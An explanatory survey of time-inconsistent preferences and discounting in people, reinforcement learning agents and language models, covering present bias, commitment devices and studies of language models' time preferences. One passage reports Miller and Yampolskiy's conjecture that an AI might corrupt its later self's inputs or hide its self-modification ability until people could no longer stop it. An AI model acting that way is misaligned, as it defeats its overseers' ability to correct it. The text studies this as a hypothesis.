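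But people can only answer so many questions, and judging a long, complicated plan takes effort. Van Roy suggests that other AI systems could help by proposing an answer with a short reason for the person to accept or reject, or by debating the options in front of the person. Answers, like choices, also mix means with ends. If the savings assistant asks its client whether she wants a larger balance at 65, she will say yes, but perhaps only because she expects it to make her feel secure. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a reward-learning model meant to separate the two by estimating both how much people like a situation and how much value they expect to follow from it. People's values also change, so an agent that asks only once may end up relying on an outdated answer.

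### Value errors in people

People can also give sincere answers that turn out to be wrong. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent academic post. The professors expected to be much happier for several years if they got it. But former assistant professors at the same university who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it.

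The people in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Gilbert (2003) later avoided this problem by following students whose university assigned them to halls of residence by lottery. The students expected their happiness to depend heavily on which hall they got, but a year later those in the popular halls were hardly happier than those in the unpopular ones. The students had paid too much attention to location and buildings, which differed between halls, and too little to social life, which was good in all of them.

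Psychologists call such mistakes errors of affective forecasting. A person who pursues tenure or a particular hall for the sake of happiness is like an agent with a wrong working goal, except that the principal is their own self a few years later. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had exaggerated the errors. People asked to predict how they will feel after an event tend to predict how they will feel *about* it, but researchers often follow up by asking how happy they are in general. Predictions were more accurate when the two questions matched. Even so, an agent should be cautious about a principal's confident predictions of what will make them happy, particularly if the choice is hard to reverse.

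People make the first kind of value error, leaving something out, when they set targets for one another. The classic account is Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Kerr observed that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. He also compared American soldiers in the Second World War, who could go home once the war was won, with those in Vietnam, who could go home after a fixed tour whether or not they had helped to win. Kerr argued that the fixed tour gave soldiers a reason to avoid danger and even to disobey orders. Unlike an aligned agent, many of these people knew what their superiors hoped for. They pursued the reward because it was in their interest, as a reward-seeking model pursues a high score from its grader.

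The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used a formal model in 1991 to show that if an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong financial incentives for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A fixed wage may then work better than a bonus. The argument for mild optimisation is similar, since it holds that it is safer not to optimise hard for an incomplete measure.

Employers and clients nevertheless routinely rely on incomplete contracts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that contracts leave things out because the parties make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and it takes a lot of work to think of every possibility and write it down. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have argued that such contracts work because courts, professional standards and social norms fill the gaps. A human adviser would probably have asked about the client's family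 before locking up her savings for thirty years, even if the form had no space for it, because advisers are supposed to ask. An AI assistant needs some equivalent of that background knowledge and a reason to act on it.

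## How an agent's preferences come to conflict over time

An agent that knows exactly what its principal values can still reverse its own plans, because the weight it gives to a benefit may change as the benefit gets closer. The savings assistant that postponed every transfer had this problem. Whether an agent has it depends on its discount function.

### Three ways to discount the future

Economists mostly use three discount functions. If *D*(*t*) is the weight that an agent gives to a benefit *t* days away, the exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic functions are, in that order:

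$$D(t)=\gamma^t \qquad\quad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt} \qquad\quad D(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t=0\\ \beta\gamma^t & \text{if } t\ge 1\end{cases}$$

Exponential discounting multiplies the weight on a reward by a constant factor γ for each day of delay. In hyperbolic discounting, *k* sets how steeply the weight falls at first. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is exponential, except that it also multiplies the weight on every day but today by a factor β, which is below 1. This factor measures present bias. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) describes the preferences it produces as the most common model of intertemporal choice in behavioural economics.

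| Days away | Exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (*k* = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.091 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.083 | 0.70 |

The exponential weight falls by 10% with each extra day of waiting. The hyperbolic weight falls by half if the extra day starts today, but by only about 8% if it starts in ten days. The quasi-hyperbolic weight falls by 30% on the first day and stays the same after that.

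An agent with the hyperbolic weights in the table prefers a benefit of 100 today to one of 150 tomorrow, because tomorrow's 150 is worth only 75 to it now. When the same choice is ten days ahead, the 100 is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the 150 is worth 150/12, or 12.5, so the agent plans to wait for the 150. It keeps to this plan until the day before, when both options are worth 50, and on the day itself it takes the 100, even though it has learned nothing new. An agent that discounts exponentially would never switch like this.

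Quasi-hyperbolic preferences reverse only when the sooner benefit becomes immediate. With the weights in the table, an agent choosing between 100 on one day and 130 the next prefers the 130 while both are in the future, because they are worth 70 and 91. When the 100 is available today, it is worth 100 and the 130 is still worth 91, so the agent prefers the 100. Hyperbolic preferences can reverse much earlier. The hyperbolic agent prefers 102 to getting 100 a day sooner only while the 100 is more than 49 days away.

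These numbers stand for benefits, such as enjoyment or relief, not sums of money. An agent that can borrow at ordinary rates should choose $150 tomorrow over $100 today, however impatient it is, because it can borrow more than $100 against the $150 and spend that today. Ericson and Laibson credit the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey with first clearly distinguishing benefits from money in this way, in 1928.

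### Which discount functions are consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asks when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it, assuming that everything turns out as they expected. Strotz separates two reasons for giving a future date a particular weight. A person may care a lot about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, or care little about it because it is months away. Only the second reason can cause a conflict, because the first stays the same as the date approaches.

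If weights depend only on distance, a benefit that is *s* days away now will have the weight *D*(*s* − Δ) after Δ days have passed. The person will rank all their remaining options as before only if every weight has grown in the same proportion:

$$D(s-\Delta)=c\,D(s)\quad\text{for every } s\ge\Delta$$

Here *c* may depend on Δ but not on *s*. The weight must therefore fall by the same fraction over every interval of the same length, which only exponential functions do. In Strotz's illustration, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Strotz calls this the "harmony case" and doubts that many people start out in it. In his account, most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn from parents and social pressure to plan as if they did not.

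Strotz's condition covers agents whose weights depend on distance alone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the discount function itself to change as the agent ages, as it might for a person who becomes less short-sighted. Let *d<sub>t</sub><sup>k</sup>* be the weight that the agent gives at time *k* to a reward at time *t*. They prove that the agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a number α<sub>k</sub> such that

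$$d_t^{\,k}=\alpha_k\,d_t^{\,1}\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

To keep its preferences consistent over time, an agent must keep the weights it first gave to each date, though it can multiply them all by the same positive number without changing how it ranks plans. If the ratio between the weights on two dates changed, there would be a pair of rewards on those dates that the agent would rank one way now and the other way later. Strotz found that when the weights depend only on how far away a date is, only exponential discounting meets this condition.

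Exponential discounting is therefore sufficient for consistency but not necessary. An agent that gives full weight to every day until 31 December and none to any later day is also consistent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its theory of a general learning agent to this broader kind of discounting, attaching a weight to each numbered step and rescaling by the total weight of the remaining steps.

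An agent that always looks a fixed distance ahead violates the condition, because its horizon moves with it. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can stop at the first step for a reward of 1/2, at the second for 2/3, at the third for 3/4, and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next passes up 1/2 for 2/3, then 2/3 for 3/4, and never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon, but it seldom seems to harm them seriously, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

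Lattimore and Hutter also show that, judged by the agent's initial preferences, the loss from its later changes of mind is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the discount functions it uses over time. A rounding error therefore does little harm. But the differences add up from step to step, and they construct a case in which the loss comes close to this limit, so an inconsistency that is small at each step can cause a large loss over a long task.

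An agent can also appear to discount hyperbolically even though its preferences don't conflict over time. Ericson and Laibson describe agents that discount a promised reward only because it might fall through, and that don't know how great the risk is. For instance, an agent may think it equally likely that a promise is safe and that it has a 50% chance of collapsing each day. The chance that the promise survives one day is then 75%, so a promised 120 tomorrow is worth 90, and the agent takes 100 now instead. If the 100 is promised in ten days and the 120 in eleven, the agent prefers the 120, because a promise that lasts ten days is almost certainly a safe one. If the promise still stands on the tenth day, the agent waits for the 120. It has become more patient by learning about the risk, and it never wants to reverse its earlier decision.

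### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

Suppose doing a task lowers an agent's utility by 6 that day and raises it by 8 the next day. The agent has a present bias of 0.7, meaning it multiplies all future utility by 0.7, and it doesn't otherwise discount the future. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, treats this value as typical of published estimates for people. The day before the task, the loss and the gain are both in the future, so the task is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and the agent wants to do it. On the day, the loss counts in full, so the task is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and the agent doesn't want to do it. This reversal happens whenever the gain is greater than the loss but 0.7 times the gain is not.

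A naive agent does not foresee this change. Like the savings assistant, it always plans to act next time and never does. It counts the cost as 6 if it acts today and 4.2 if it acts tomorrow, so tomorrow always looks better. A higher payoff would not help, because the agent values the payoff the same whether it comes tomorrow or the day after. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who can bear the cost of quitting or die painfully, and who always means to quit later.

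A sophisticated agent knows that its later preferences will differ. For the task that pays 8, this knowledge only spares it from disappointment. It correctly predicts that it will not do the task tomorrow, and it doesn't want to do it today either. Foresight becomes useful when the task is worth doing even on the day itself and delay has a price. Suppose the payoff starts at 12 and falls by 1 for each day that the agent waits:

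| Day | Payoff | Value on the day | Value from any earlier day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.4 | – |
| 2 | 11 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 8 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

Each day, the naive agent compares doing the task now with doing it tomorrow, and always prefers tomorrow. By day 5 the task is no longer worth doing that day, and the agent never does it. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. It would not do the task on day 5 or later, so on day 4 it would do the task rather than lose the chance. On days 2 and 3 it would wait for day 4. On day 1 it therefore chooses between 2.4 for doing the task now and 2.1 for doing it on day 4, and does it immediately.

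An agent that only partly foresees its future present bias may do no better than one that doesn't foresee it at all. An agent with a present bias of 0.7 that expects a bias of 0.85 in future puts the task off on each of the first four days, because each time it expects to do the task a day or two later. On day 5 it gives up, as the naive agent does.

But sophistication can make things worse when the benefit comes first. Suppose a bottle of wine would give 10 units of pleasure today, 13 tomorrow and 17 the day after. With the same present bias, the naive agent plans to wait for the 17, since 0.7 × 17 is 11.9, but opens the bottle on the second day, when 13 now beats 11.9. The sophisticated agent foresees that waiting would get it only tomorrow's 13, which is worth 9.1 to it today, so it opens the bottle at once for 10. O'Donoghue and Rabin show in *Doing It Now or Later* that, in general,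 sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people do pleasant things even sooner. A small present bias can severely harm only naive people when the costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when the rewards are immediate.

A sophisticated agent may also be able to commit itself. On the day before the task that pays 8, it would pay up to 1.4 immediately for something that forces it to act, or up to 2 if the fee were due later, because it discounts the fee too. A naive agent would pay nothing, since it expects to do the task anyway. A commitment can also work while leaving the agent free to skip the task. On the day, the agent falls only 0.4 short of wanting to do it, so the threat of an immediate fine slightly larger than 0.4 is enough to make it act, and it never has to pay the fine.

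Strotz admitted to taking a nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although this meant losing interest, and thought the real puzzle was why people don't commit themselves more often. Strotz's answer was that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have. Laibson gives a numerical example in which an agent with a present bias of 0.7 must do a one-hour task. The value of its time varies randomly from day to day between 0 and 40 dollars, and each day of delay costs 5 dollars. If the agent binds itself to do the task on the first day, the expected cost is 20 dollars. If it leaves the day open, it will procrastinate somewhat, but it will also tend to pick a day when its time is worth less, and the expected cost is about 16 dollars, including the delays. Even a fully sophisticated agent would therefore rather not commit itself. In other versions of the problem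 it would, but in most of those it would no longer do so if commitment cost 5 dollars.

An agent may want to restrict its future choices even if its preferences don't conflict over time. Ericson and Laibson discuss models in which a person's preferences are consistent but resisting temptation is unpleasant. Someone who would go to the gym anyway may still pay to rule out a nap, to avoid the struggle of resisting it. A present-biased agent, by contrast, would pay only for a commitment that changed its behavior.

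### How bad procrastination can get

Kleinberg and Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) represents a project as a network. Each point is a stage of progress, and each link is a step with a cost. A naive agent has to get from the start to the goal. At each point, it finds the route that seems to have the lowest total cost, counting the next step in full and multiplying the cost of all later steps by β. It takes one step along that route and then recalculates.

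In their first example, β is 1/2 and there are three routes. The first has steps costing 16, 2 and 2, a total of 20. The second and third share a first step that costs 8. The second then has steps costing 8 and 8, for a total of 24, and the third has steps costing 2 and 16, for a total of 26. To the agent, the three routes appear to cost 18, 16 and 17, so it starts on the second. After the first step, the rest of the second route appears to cost 12 and the rest of the third only 10, so it switches. Its total cost is 26, the highest of the three, on a route it had not planned to take when it set out.

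The loss can be far greater. In another network, the agent can finish the project on any day or wait at no cost. Finishing costs 1 on the first day, but the cost is multiplied by μ for each day of waiting, and the agent must finish by day *n*. As long as βμ is less than 1, the agent prefers finishing the next day to finishing now, so it waits until the last day and finishes at a cost of μ<sup>n</sup> instead of 1. With a present bias of 0.7, μ can be 1.4. On any given day, finishing tomorrow then appears to cost 98% of what finishing today costs, so the agent only slightly prefers to wait. Yet its final cost is about 29 times the minimum if the deadline is ten days away, about 840 times for twenty days and about 24,000 times for thirty.

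Kleinberg and Oren prove that if the agent's cost, relative to the best route, grows exponentially with the number of points in a network, then the network contains a large version of this same pattern, with a long chain of stages that each offer their own way to the goal. A designer who wants to protect a naive agent from the worst losses can therefore look for such chains. Foresight also helps. A sophisticated agent facing the same thirty days would know that waiting more than a day would bring a cost of at least 1.96, which looks like 1.37 to it now. It would therefore finish today or tomorrow, at a cost of at most 1.4.

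When the agent is free to give up, it can waste effort on projects it never finishes. With β at 1/2, suppose a project has two steps, which cost 1 and 4, and a reward of 7 at the end. At the start the agent sees a total cost of 1 + 4/2 = 3 and a reward of 7/2 = 3.5, so it begins. After the first step it compares a cost of 4 with a reward of 3.5 and stops. Kleinberg and Oren also describe a student with the same present bias who must complete two projects in a three-week course. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and passing the course is worth 16. She plans to do both in the last week, but when it arrives the cost is 9 and the reward looks like 8, so she drops out. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she passes. The requirement helps her by removing an option, which could never help an agent with consistent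 preferences.

### A rational AI in conflict with its later self

Much writing about advanced AI assumes that it will be rational. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that a rational AI could still have preferences that conflict over time. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without cycles and picks the one it ranks highest. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can meet this definition every day and still rank the same options differently from one day to the next. The definition does not require exponential discounting, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937 while stressing how arbitrary it was.

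In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) go further and argue that a properly forward-looking agent must be inconsistent. Such an agent cares about its overall well-being on every future day, which includes how it will then feel about the days after that. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1/2 to its overall well-being tomorrow and 1/4 to its well-being the day after. Tomorrow's pleasures then have a weight of 1/2. The next day's pleasures have a weight of 1/4 directly and another 1/4 through their effect on tomorrow's well-being, for a total of 1/2. The agent therefore values the two days' pleasures equally today, but when tomorrow comes it will care twice as much about that day's pleasures as about the next day's.

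Miller and Yampolskiy think an AI could acquire conflicting preferences by accident or from people. They argue that a utility function that emerged unpredictably from the AI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting are. This is weak evidence, since training may favour some discount functions over others, and developers normally train reinforcement learning systems with a constant discount factor. An AI seems more likely to acquire conflicting preferences by copying people, given how often they show present bias.

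An AI that noticed the conflict might rewrite its own utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing the weight 1/(1 + *t*) with 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the time since the change. If the agent makes the change ten days before the choice between 100 and 150, the weights are still 1/11 and 1/12 on the day of the choice, and it waits for the 150 as planned. The new weights satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition because each reward keeps the weight it had when the agent made the change.

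The AI might leave its utility function unchanged because its creators blocked such changes, because it doesn't want them, or because it can more easily constrain its later self by other means. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its later self's intelligence or resources, or corrupt the information that the later self receives, so that following the old plan becomes safer than making a new one. It might also hide its ability to change itself until people could no longer stop it. Even a successful rewrite of the utility function would depend on a reliable clock, and relativity complicates timekeeping for a system that expects to travel at close to the speed of light.

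All this is conjecture, but a milder version could affect an aligned agent. Suppose the savings assistant realises that it will keep postponing the transfers, so it locks them in for the year. If its client then loses her job, she may not be able to stop them. An aligned agent would do better to tell her about the problem and let her set up automatic transfers that she could cancel.

### Learning a plan that depends on the date

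Reinforcement learning researchers have run into the same issue while trying to build agents that discount hyperbolically. A reinforcement learning agent normally learns a policy that chooses an action from the current situation alone, which is enough when the discount factor is constant. But a hyperbolic agent that evaluates every choice from its first day prefers the 100 if the choice comes up that day and the 150 if the identical choice comes up ten days later, so it needs to know the date as well as the situation.

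Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, build the date into the calculation. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* at time *t* is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next situation, *s*′:

$$Q_t(s,a)=R(s,a)+\frac{d_{t+1}}{d_t}\,\max_{a'}Q_{t+1}(s',a')$$

Here *d<sub>t</sub>* is the weight the agent gives, on its first day, to a reward at time *t*. With exponential discounting, the ratio in front of the second term is γ at every date. With hyperbolic weights, the ratio rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth, so the agent becomes steadily more patient. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a similar class of problems, at least one best policy assigns a single action to each situation at each time, without randomizing.

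An earlier method, which William Fedus and colleagues published in 2019, doesn't account for the date. It relies on the fact that the average of γ<sup>t</sup> over all values of γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + *t*). The agent learns what each action is worth under several constant discount factors and averages the results. Because it takes the same average at every step, it always chooses as if it were on its first day, and on day ten it takes the 100. Moghimi and colleagues correct this by shifting the average over time towards higher factors, which discount future rewards less. After ten steps, a factor of 0.95 keeps about 60% of its original weight, but a factor of 0.5 keeps only 0.1%.

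They compared the two methods on 50 Atari games, training each agent three times per game on 40 million frames. The corrected agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It also kept a considerable advantage over a version of the older method that was given the date but still restarted its preferences at each step, so the gain did not come merely from having the date. The results show that conflict over time can hurt an artificial agent in practice, though the comparison covers only agents that discount hyperbolically.

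Hyperbolic discounting also causes difficulty when a task has no end. An exponential agent can estimate the value of its situation by repeatedly updating a rough guess, because each update multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ, which is less than 1. As the hyperbolic ratio approaches 1, the errors no longer reliably shrink. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the ratio below 1, so that the agent discounts hyperbolically at first and exponentially after that.

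### What each remedy gives up

Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose an AI's utility function to choose a consistent one, and exponential discounting is the simplest. But it may misrepresent the principal's preferences. If a client gives tomorrow half the weight of today and the tenth day 1/11, no constant daily discount factor fits both. A factor of 0.5 matches tomorrow but gives the tenth day a weight of about 1/1,000. A factor of 0.79 matches the tenth day but gives tomorrow too much weight. Either choice removes a conflict over time but introduces a value error, which may be a good trade if the client regards her own impatience as a weakness. Strotz suggests trusting people's own judgement when neither date is close, since they can probably weigh 1960 against 1970 as well as anybody else can.

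The designer can keep the client's actual weights by fixing them on a starting date and binding the agent to the resulting plan, which is in effect what Moghimi and colleagues do. Their agent has no time conflict because it always acts on the preferences it started with. The plan specifies what to do in every situation the designer foresaw, but it can't adapt to unforeseen events or to changes in what the client wants. It also gives the starting date a special importance that may be hard to justify. Two assistants that began work a year apart would give the same client different advice, and an assistant that reset its clock whenever it restarted would bring back the conflict the plan was meant to remove.

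If the agent cannot bind itself, it can treat its successive selves as players in a game, each of whom controls one step and has its own preferences. *Being serious about non-commitment* compares these players to successive governments, since today's government cannot count on the next to carry out its plans. The sophisticated agent in the earlier examples reasons this way and looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a plan that no self would gain by abandoning at its own step, given what the others will do. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward it values at 8 or continue towards one it values at 9. If it continues, its next self will prefer a different outcome, which the present self values at only 5, so the present self takes the 8.

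Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such plan exists for every environment and discount function they consider. To find it, the agent must know exactly how it will discount at every future step, and it gives up outcomes it could have had if it could bind itself. There may also be more than one equilibrium. The agent that looks only two steps ahead has two, one in which it would stop at any odd-numbered step, which yields 1/2, and one in which it would stop at any even-numbered step, which yields 2/3. The first self can choose the better one because it moves first, but in general it is unclear how the selves would settle on the same plan. Lattimore and Hutter see this as a further reason to give the agent consistent preferences from the start.

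## Conflict over time in people and in language models

The agents in the last section had explicitly specified discount functions. Researchers can't directly observe the discount function of a person or a language model, so they infer it from the person's or model's choices. The clearest evidence of conflict over time is a preference that reverses as the choice draws nearer.

### Reversals in pigeons and people

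In 1974, the psychiatrist George Ainslie reported an experiment in which ten pigeons could peck a key for a little food immediately, or leave it alone for a few seconds and get more. Most of them pecked it on over 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of a different colour, available slightly earlier in each trial. Pecking it kept the first key from becoming available, so the pigeon had to wait for the larger reward. Three of the ten pecked the early key consistently, and they ignored it when it made no difference to what came next. They seem to have preferred the larger reward when both were still some time away and the smaller one when it was about to be available, and to have learned to act before their preference changed. Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein tested this directly in 1981 by adding the same delay to both rewards. Pigeons that chose the smaller reward when the delays were short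 switched to the larger one when both delays were longer.

Economists usually summarise human present bias with the factor β from quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Someone with no present bias has a β of 1, and most of the earlier examples used 0.7. Many experiments estimate β from choices about money, but people need not spend money on the day it arrives. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger used work instead. Students in California divided tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two future dates. When the first date arrived, they divided the tasks again and assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had planned. This corresponds to a β of about 0.9. In a companion experiment about money, β was about 0.97.

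The students could also choose to make their original plan more likely to count. When this was free, 59% accepted, and they tended to have more present bias than those who declined. Hardly any would pay even 25 cents for it.

Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using a method in which people split a budget between an earlier and a later date. On average people were present-biased, but only slightly when the budget was money. Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang (2021) covered a wider range of methods in their meta-analysis, with 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish strong effects, and correcting for this raised the average for money to 0.87.

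Such differences can decide whether somebody saves. The savings assistant compared a cost of 500 dollars now with later benefits of 600. With a β of 0.82, it values those benefits at 492 dollars and postpones the transfer, but with a β of 0.87, it values them at 522 and makes it.

Whether the money is real seems to matter less. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compares choices about real and hypothetical money in the laboratory, in the field and online. Not all preference reversals go the way present bias predicts. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) cites experiments by Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler in which adding the same delay to both rewards sometimes made people less willing to wait for the larger one, especially when the delays were short.

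Most researchers ask all their questions on one day and infer a reversal from the difference between near and distant choices. Yoram Halevy (2015) checked this by bringing people back to make the same choice when the rewards were closer. At least half chose consistently over time, but a quarter of those had shown different preferences for near and distant rewards on a single day. About half of the people who reversed their choice had shown no such difference. Answers from one day are therefore weak evidence about what a particular person will do later.

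### Three accounts of weakness of will

Weakness of will can be understood as a reversal of preference, but philosophers have offered other accounts. Suppose the savings client plans in January to save 500 dollars in February, but then spends the money on a coat that month.

On Ainslie's account, her preference reversed for a while. In January she preferred saving, in February she preferred the coat, and by March she wished she had saved. She did what she most wanted at each moment, so the conflict was between her preferences at different times.

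Ainslie also explains that people resist temptation by seeing today's choice as a precedent for many later ones and choosing for the whole series. The hyperbolic agent from the last section prefers 100 today to 150 tomorrow. If it faces the same choice every day and decides for the next eight days together, it values always taking the sooner reward at about 272 and always waiting at about 274, so it waits. An exponential discounter would gain nothing from this, because extra days would raise both totals in the same proportion. The method is fragile, since an agent that makes one exception has less reason to believe it will wait tomorrow.

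Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) describes a different case, in which a weak-willed person intentionally acts against what they judge best at the time. The client stands in the shop, judges that she would do better to save, and buys the coat anyway. This can happen without temptation. In one of Davidson's examples, a man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He concludes that, all things considered, he would do better to stay in bed and get a good night's sleep, but he feels he ought to brush them and gets up.

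This is puzzling because it is natural to think that people do what they judge best when they are free to do it. Davidson answers that the man has only judged where his reasons point. He can accept that judgement without forming the further one, on which he would act, that staying in bed is simply better. He is irrational, but he doesn't contradict himself. This account doesn't require his preferences to change over time. Of the three errors, his error most resembles a competence error, because he has the right goal and the right judgement but fails to act on them.

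Richard Holton argued in *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999) that weakness of will is a readiness to abandon resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand a temptation they expect. If the client resolved in January to walk past the shops in February, and dropped the resolution at the first sale, she was weak-willed, even if by then she had persuaded herself that the coat was a good idea. She was not weak-willed if she dropped it because she had lost her job and needed the money for rent. On this account, she is weak-willed if she revised her resolution too easily, which she might have done because her preferences reversed or because she reopens every question whenever it crosses her mind.

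Someone who acts against their judgement without ever having made a resolution is weak-willed on Davidson's account but not on Holton's. Joshua May and Holton surveyed ordinary speakers in 2012 and found that neither account alone matched how people use the phrase "weakness of will".

### A trial of commitment

If people foresee their reversals, some should want to restrict their own choices, as three of Ainslie's pigeons did. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines and reported the results in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They offered 710 randomly selected clients an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount of their choice. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so its only advantage was that it restricted withdrawals.

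Of these clients, 202 (28%) opened an account. Women whose survey answers had suggested present bias were more likely to open one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. That average includes clients who turned the account down, so the effect on those who used it was presumably larger.

About half of the people who opened an account never added to their first deposit, and a follow-up roughly two and a half years after the start no longer found a statistically significant effect on savings. In 2010, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin reported that the offer of an account had given women more say in household decisions. Some women may have wanted to protect the money from their husbands rather than from their own later preferences.

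A stricter commitment can do harm. Anett John offered people in the Philippines an account in which they committed to regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports that 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. We would expect this if people foresee only part of their present bias and so choose a penalty too small to make them act. An AI assistant that helps its client commit could also choose too small a penalty if it underestimates how strongly she will be tempted.

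### What language models choose between now and later

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put similar questions to language models, asking them to choose between $1,000 now and between $500 and $30,000 one to sixty months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the model gave money at that delay half the weight of immediate money. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted how GPT-4o weighted money at different delays, while an exponential curve fitted badly. Among models whose answers were consistent enough to analyse, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as model size increased.

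Every choice in this experiment starts from the same date, so the results don't establish that large models have the same time conflict as people. A hyperbolic curve measured in January shows how the model compares February with March at that point, but whether its preference reverses depends on how it compares them in February. An agent that fixes its hyperbolic discount weights on a starting date, like the one Moghimi and colleagues built, would produce the same curve and never reverse its preference. A model that starts each conversation afresh seems more likely to reverse, but only if its discount weights are stable enough for the curve to predict its next answer.

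The evidence suggests that they often are not. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, which psychologists use to estimate *k*, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting. A reward loses half its value after 1/*k* days:

| Who answered | *k* | Days until a reward loses half its value |
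|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 40 |

By this measure, the models are several times more patient than people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then ran a finer test on the two Qwen models, raising the later sum until the model switched to it. The smaller model switched on 26 of the 27 questions, but its average *k* was now 0.076, far steeper than in people. When it had to explain its reasoning first, it switched on only 10. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, with the explanation that immediate money is useful. In another run, the researchers asked it to answer as a heroin patient. It chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later sum at $925. Its explanations were almost the same, and both argued for taking the $47.

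Other studies disagree about whether models are patient. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model discounted more steeply than people do. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compares seven models with people in 53 countries and places the models towards the patient end of the range. Gemini's median β was 1.13, the reverse of present bias, and four of the other models preferred a reward more the later it came. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models' choices fitted no orderly pattern of discounting. Newer models may be more consistent. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and another sum later, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

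But recent models still respond strongly to how the question arises. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the same 27-item questionnaire to seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were patient by default. Adding a sentence that asked them to imagine being under pressure raised *k* 2.8-fold in a new conversation, and 12.6-fold when it followed answers they had just given. In the follow-up, the models answered the same questions differently a moment later with no new facts about the money, but they had received a strong hint that the user expected different answers. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models are responding to cues in the conversation and do not have a stable trait.

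Some failures that involve time have nothing to do with preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. In some versions the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they studied most closely, chose the payment that would arrive too late about half the time. It mostly picked whichever option was listed first. Only leading models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and those in the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models did so by taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline was under ten years, a rule that happens to be right for these questions.

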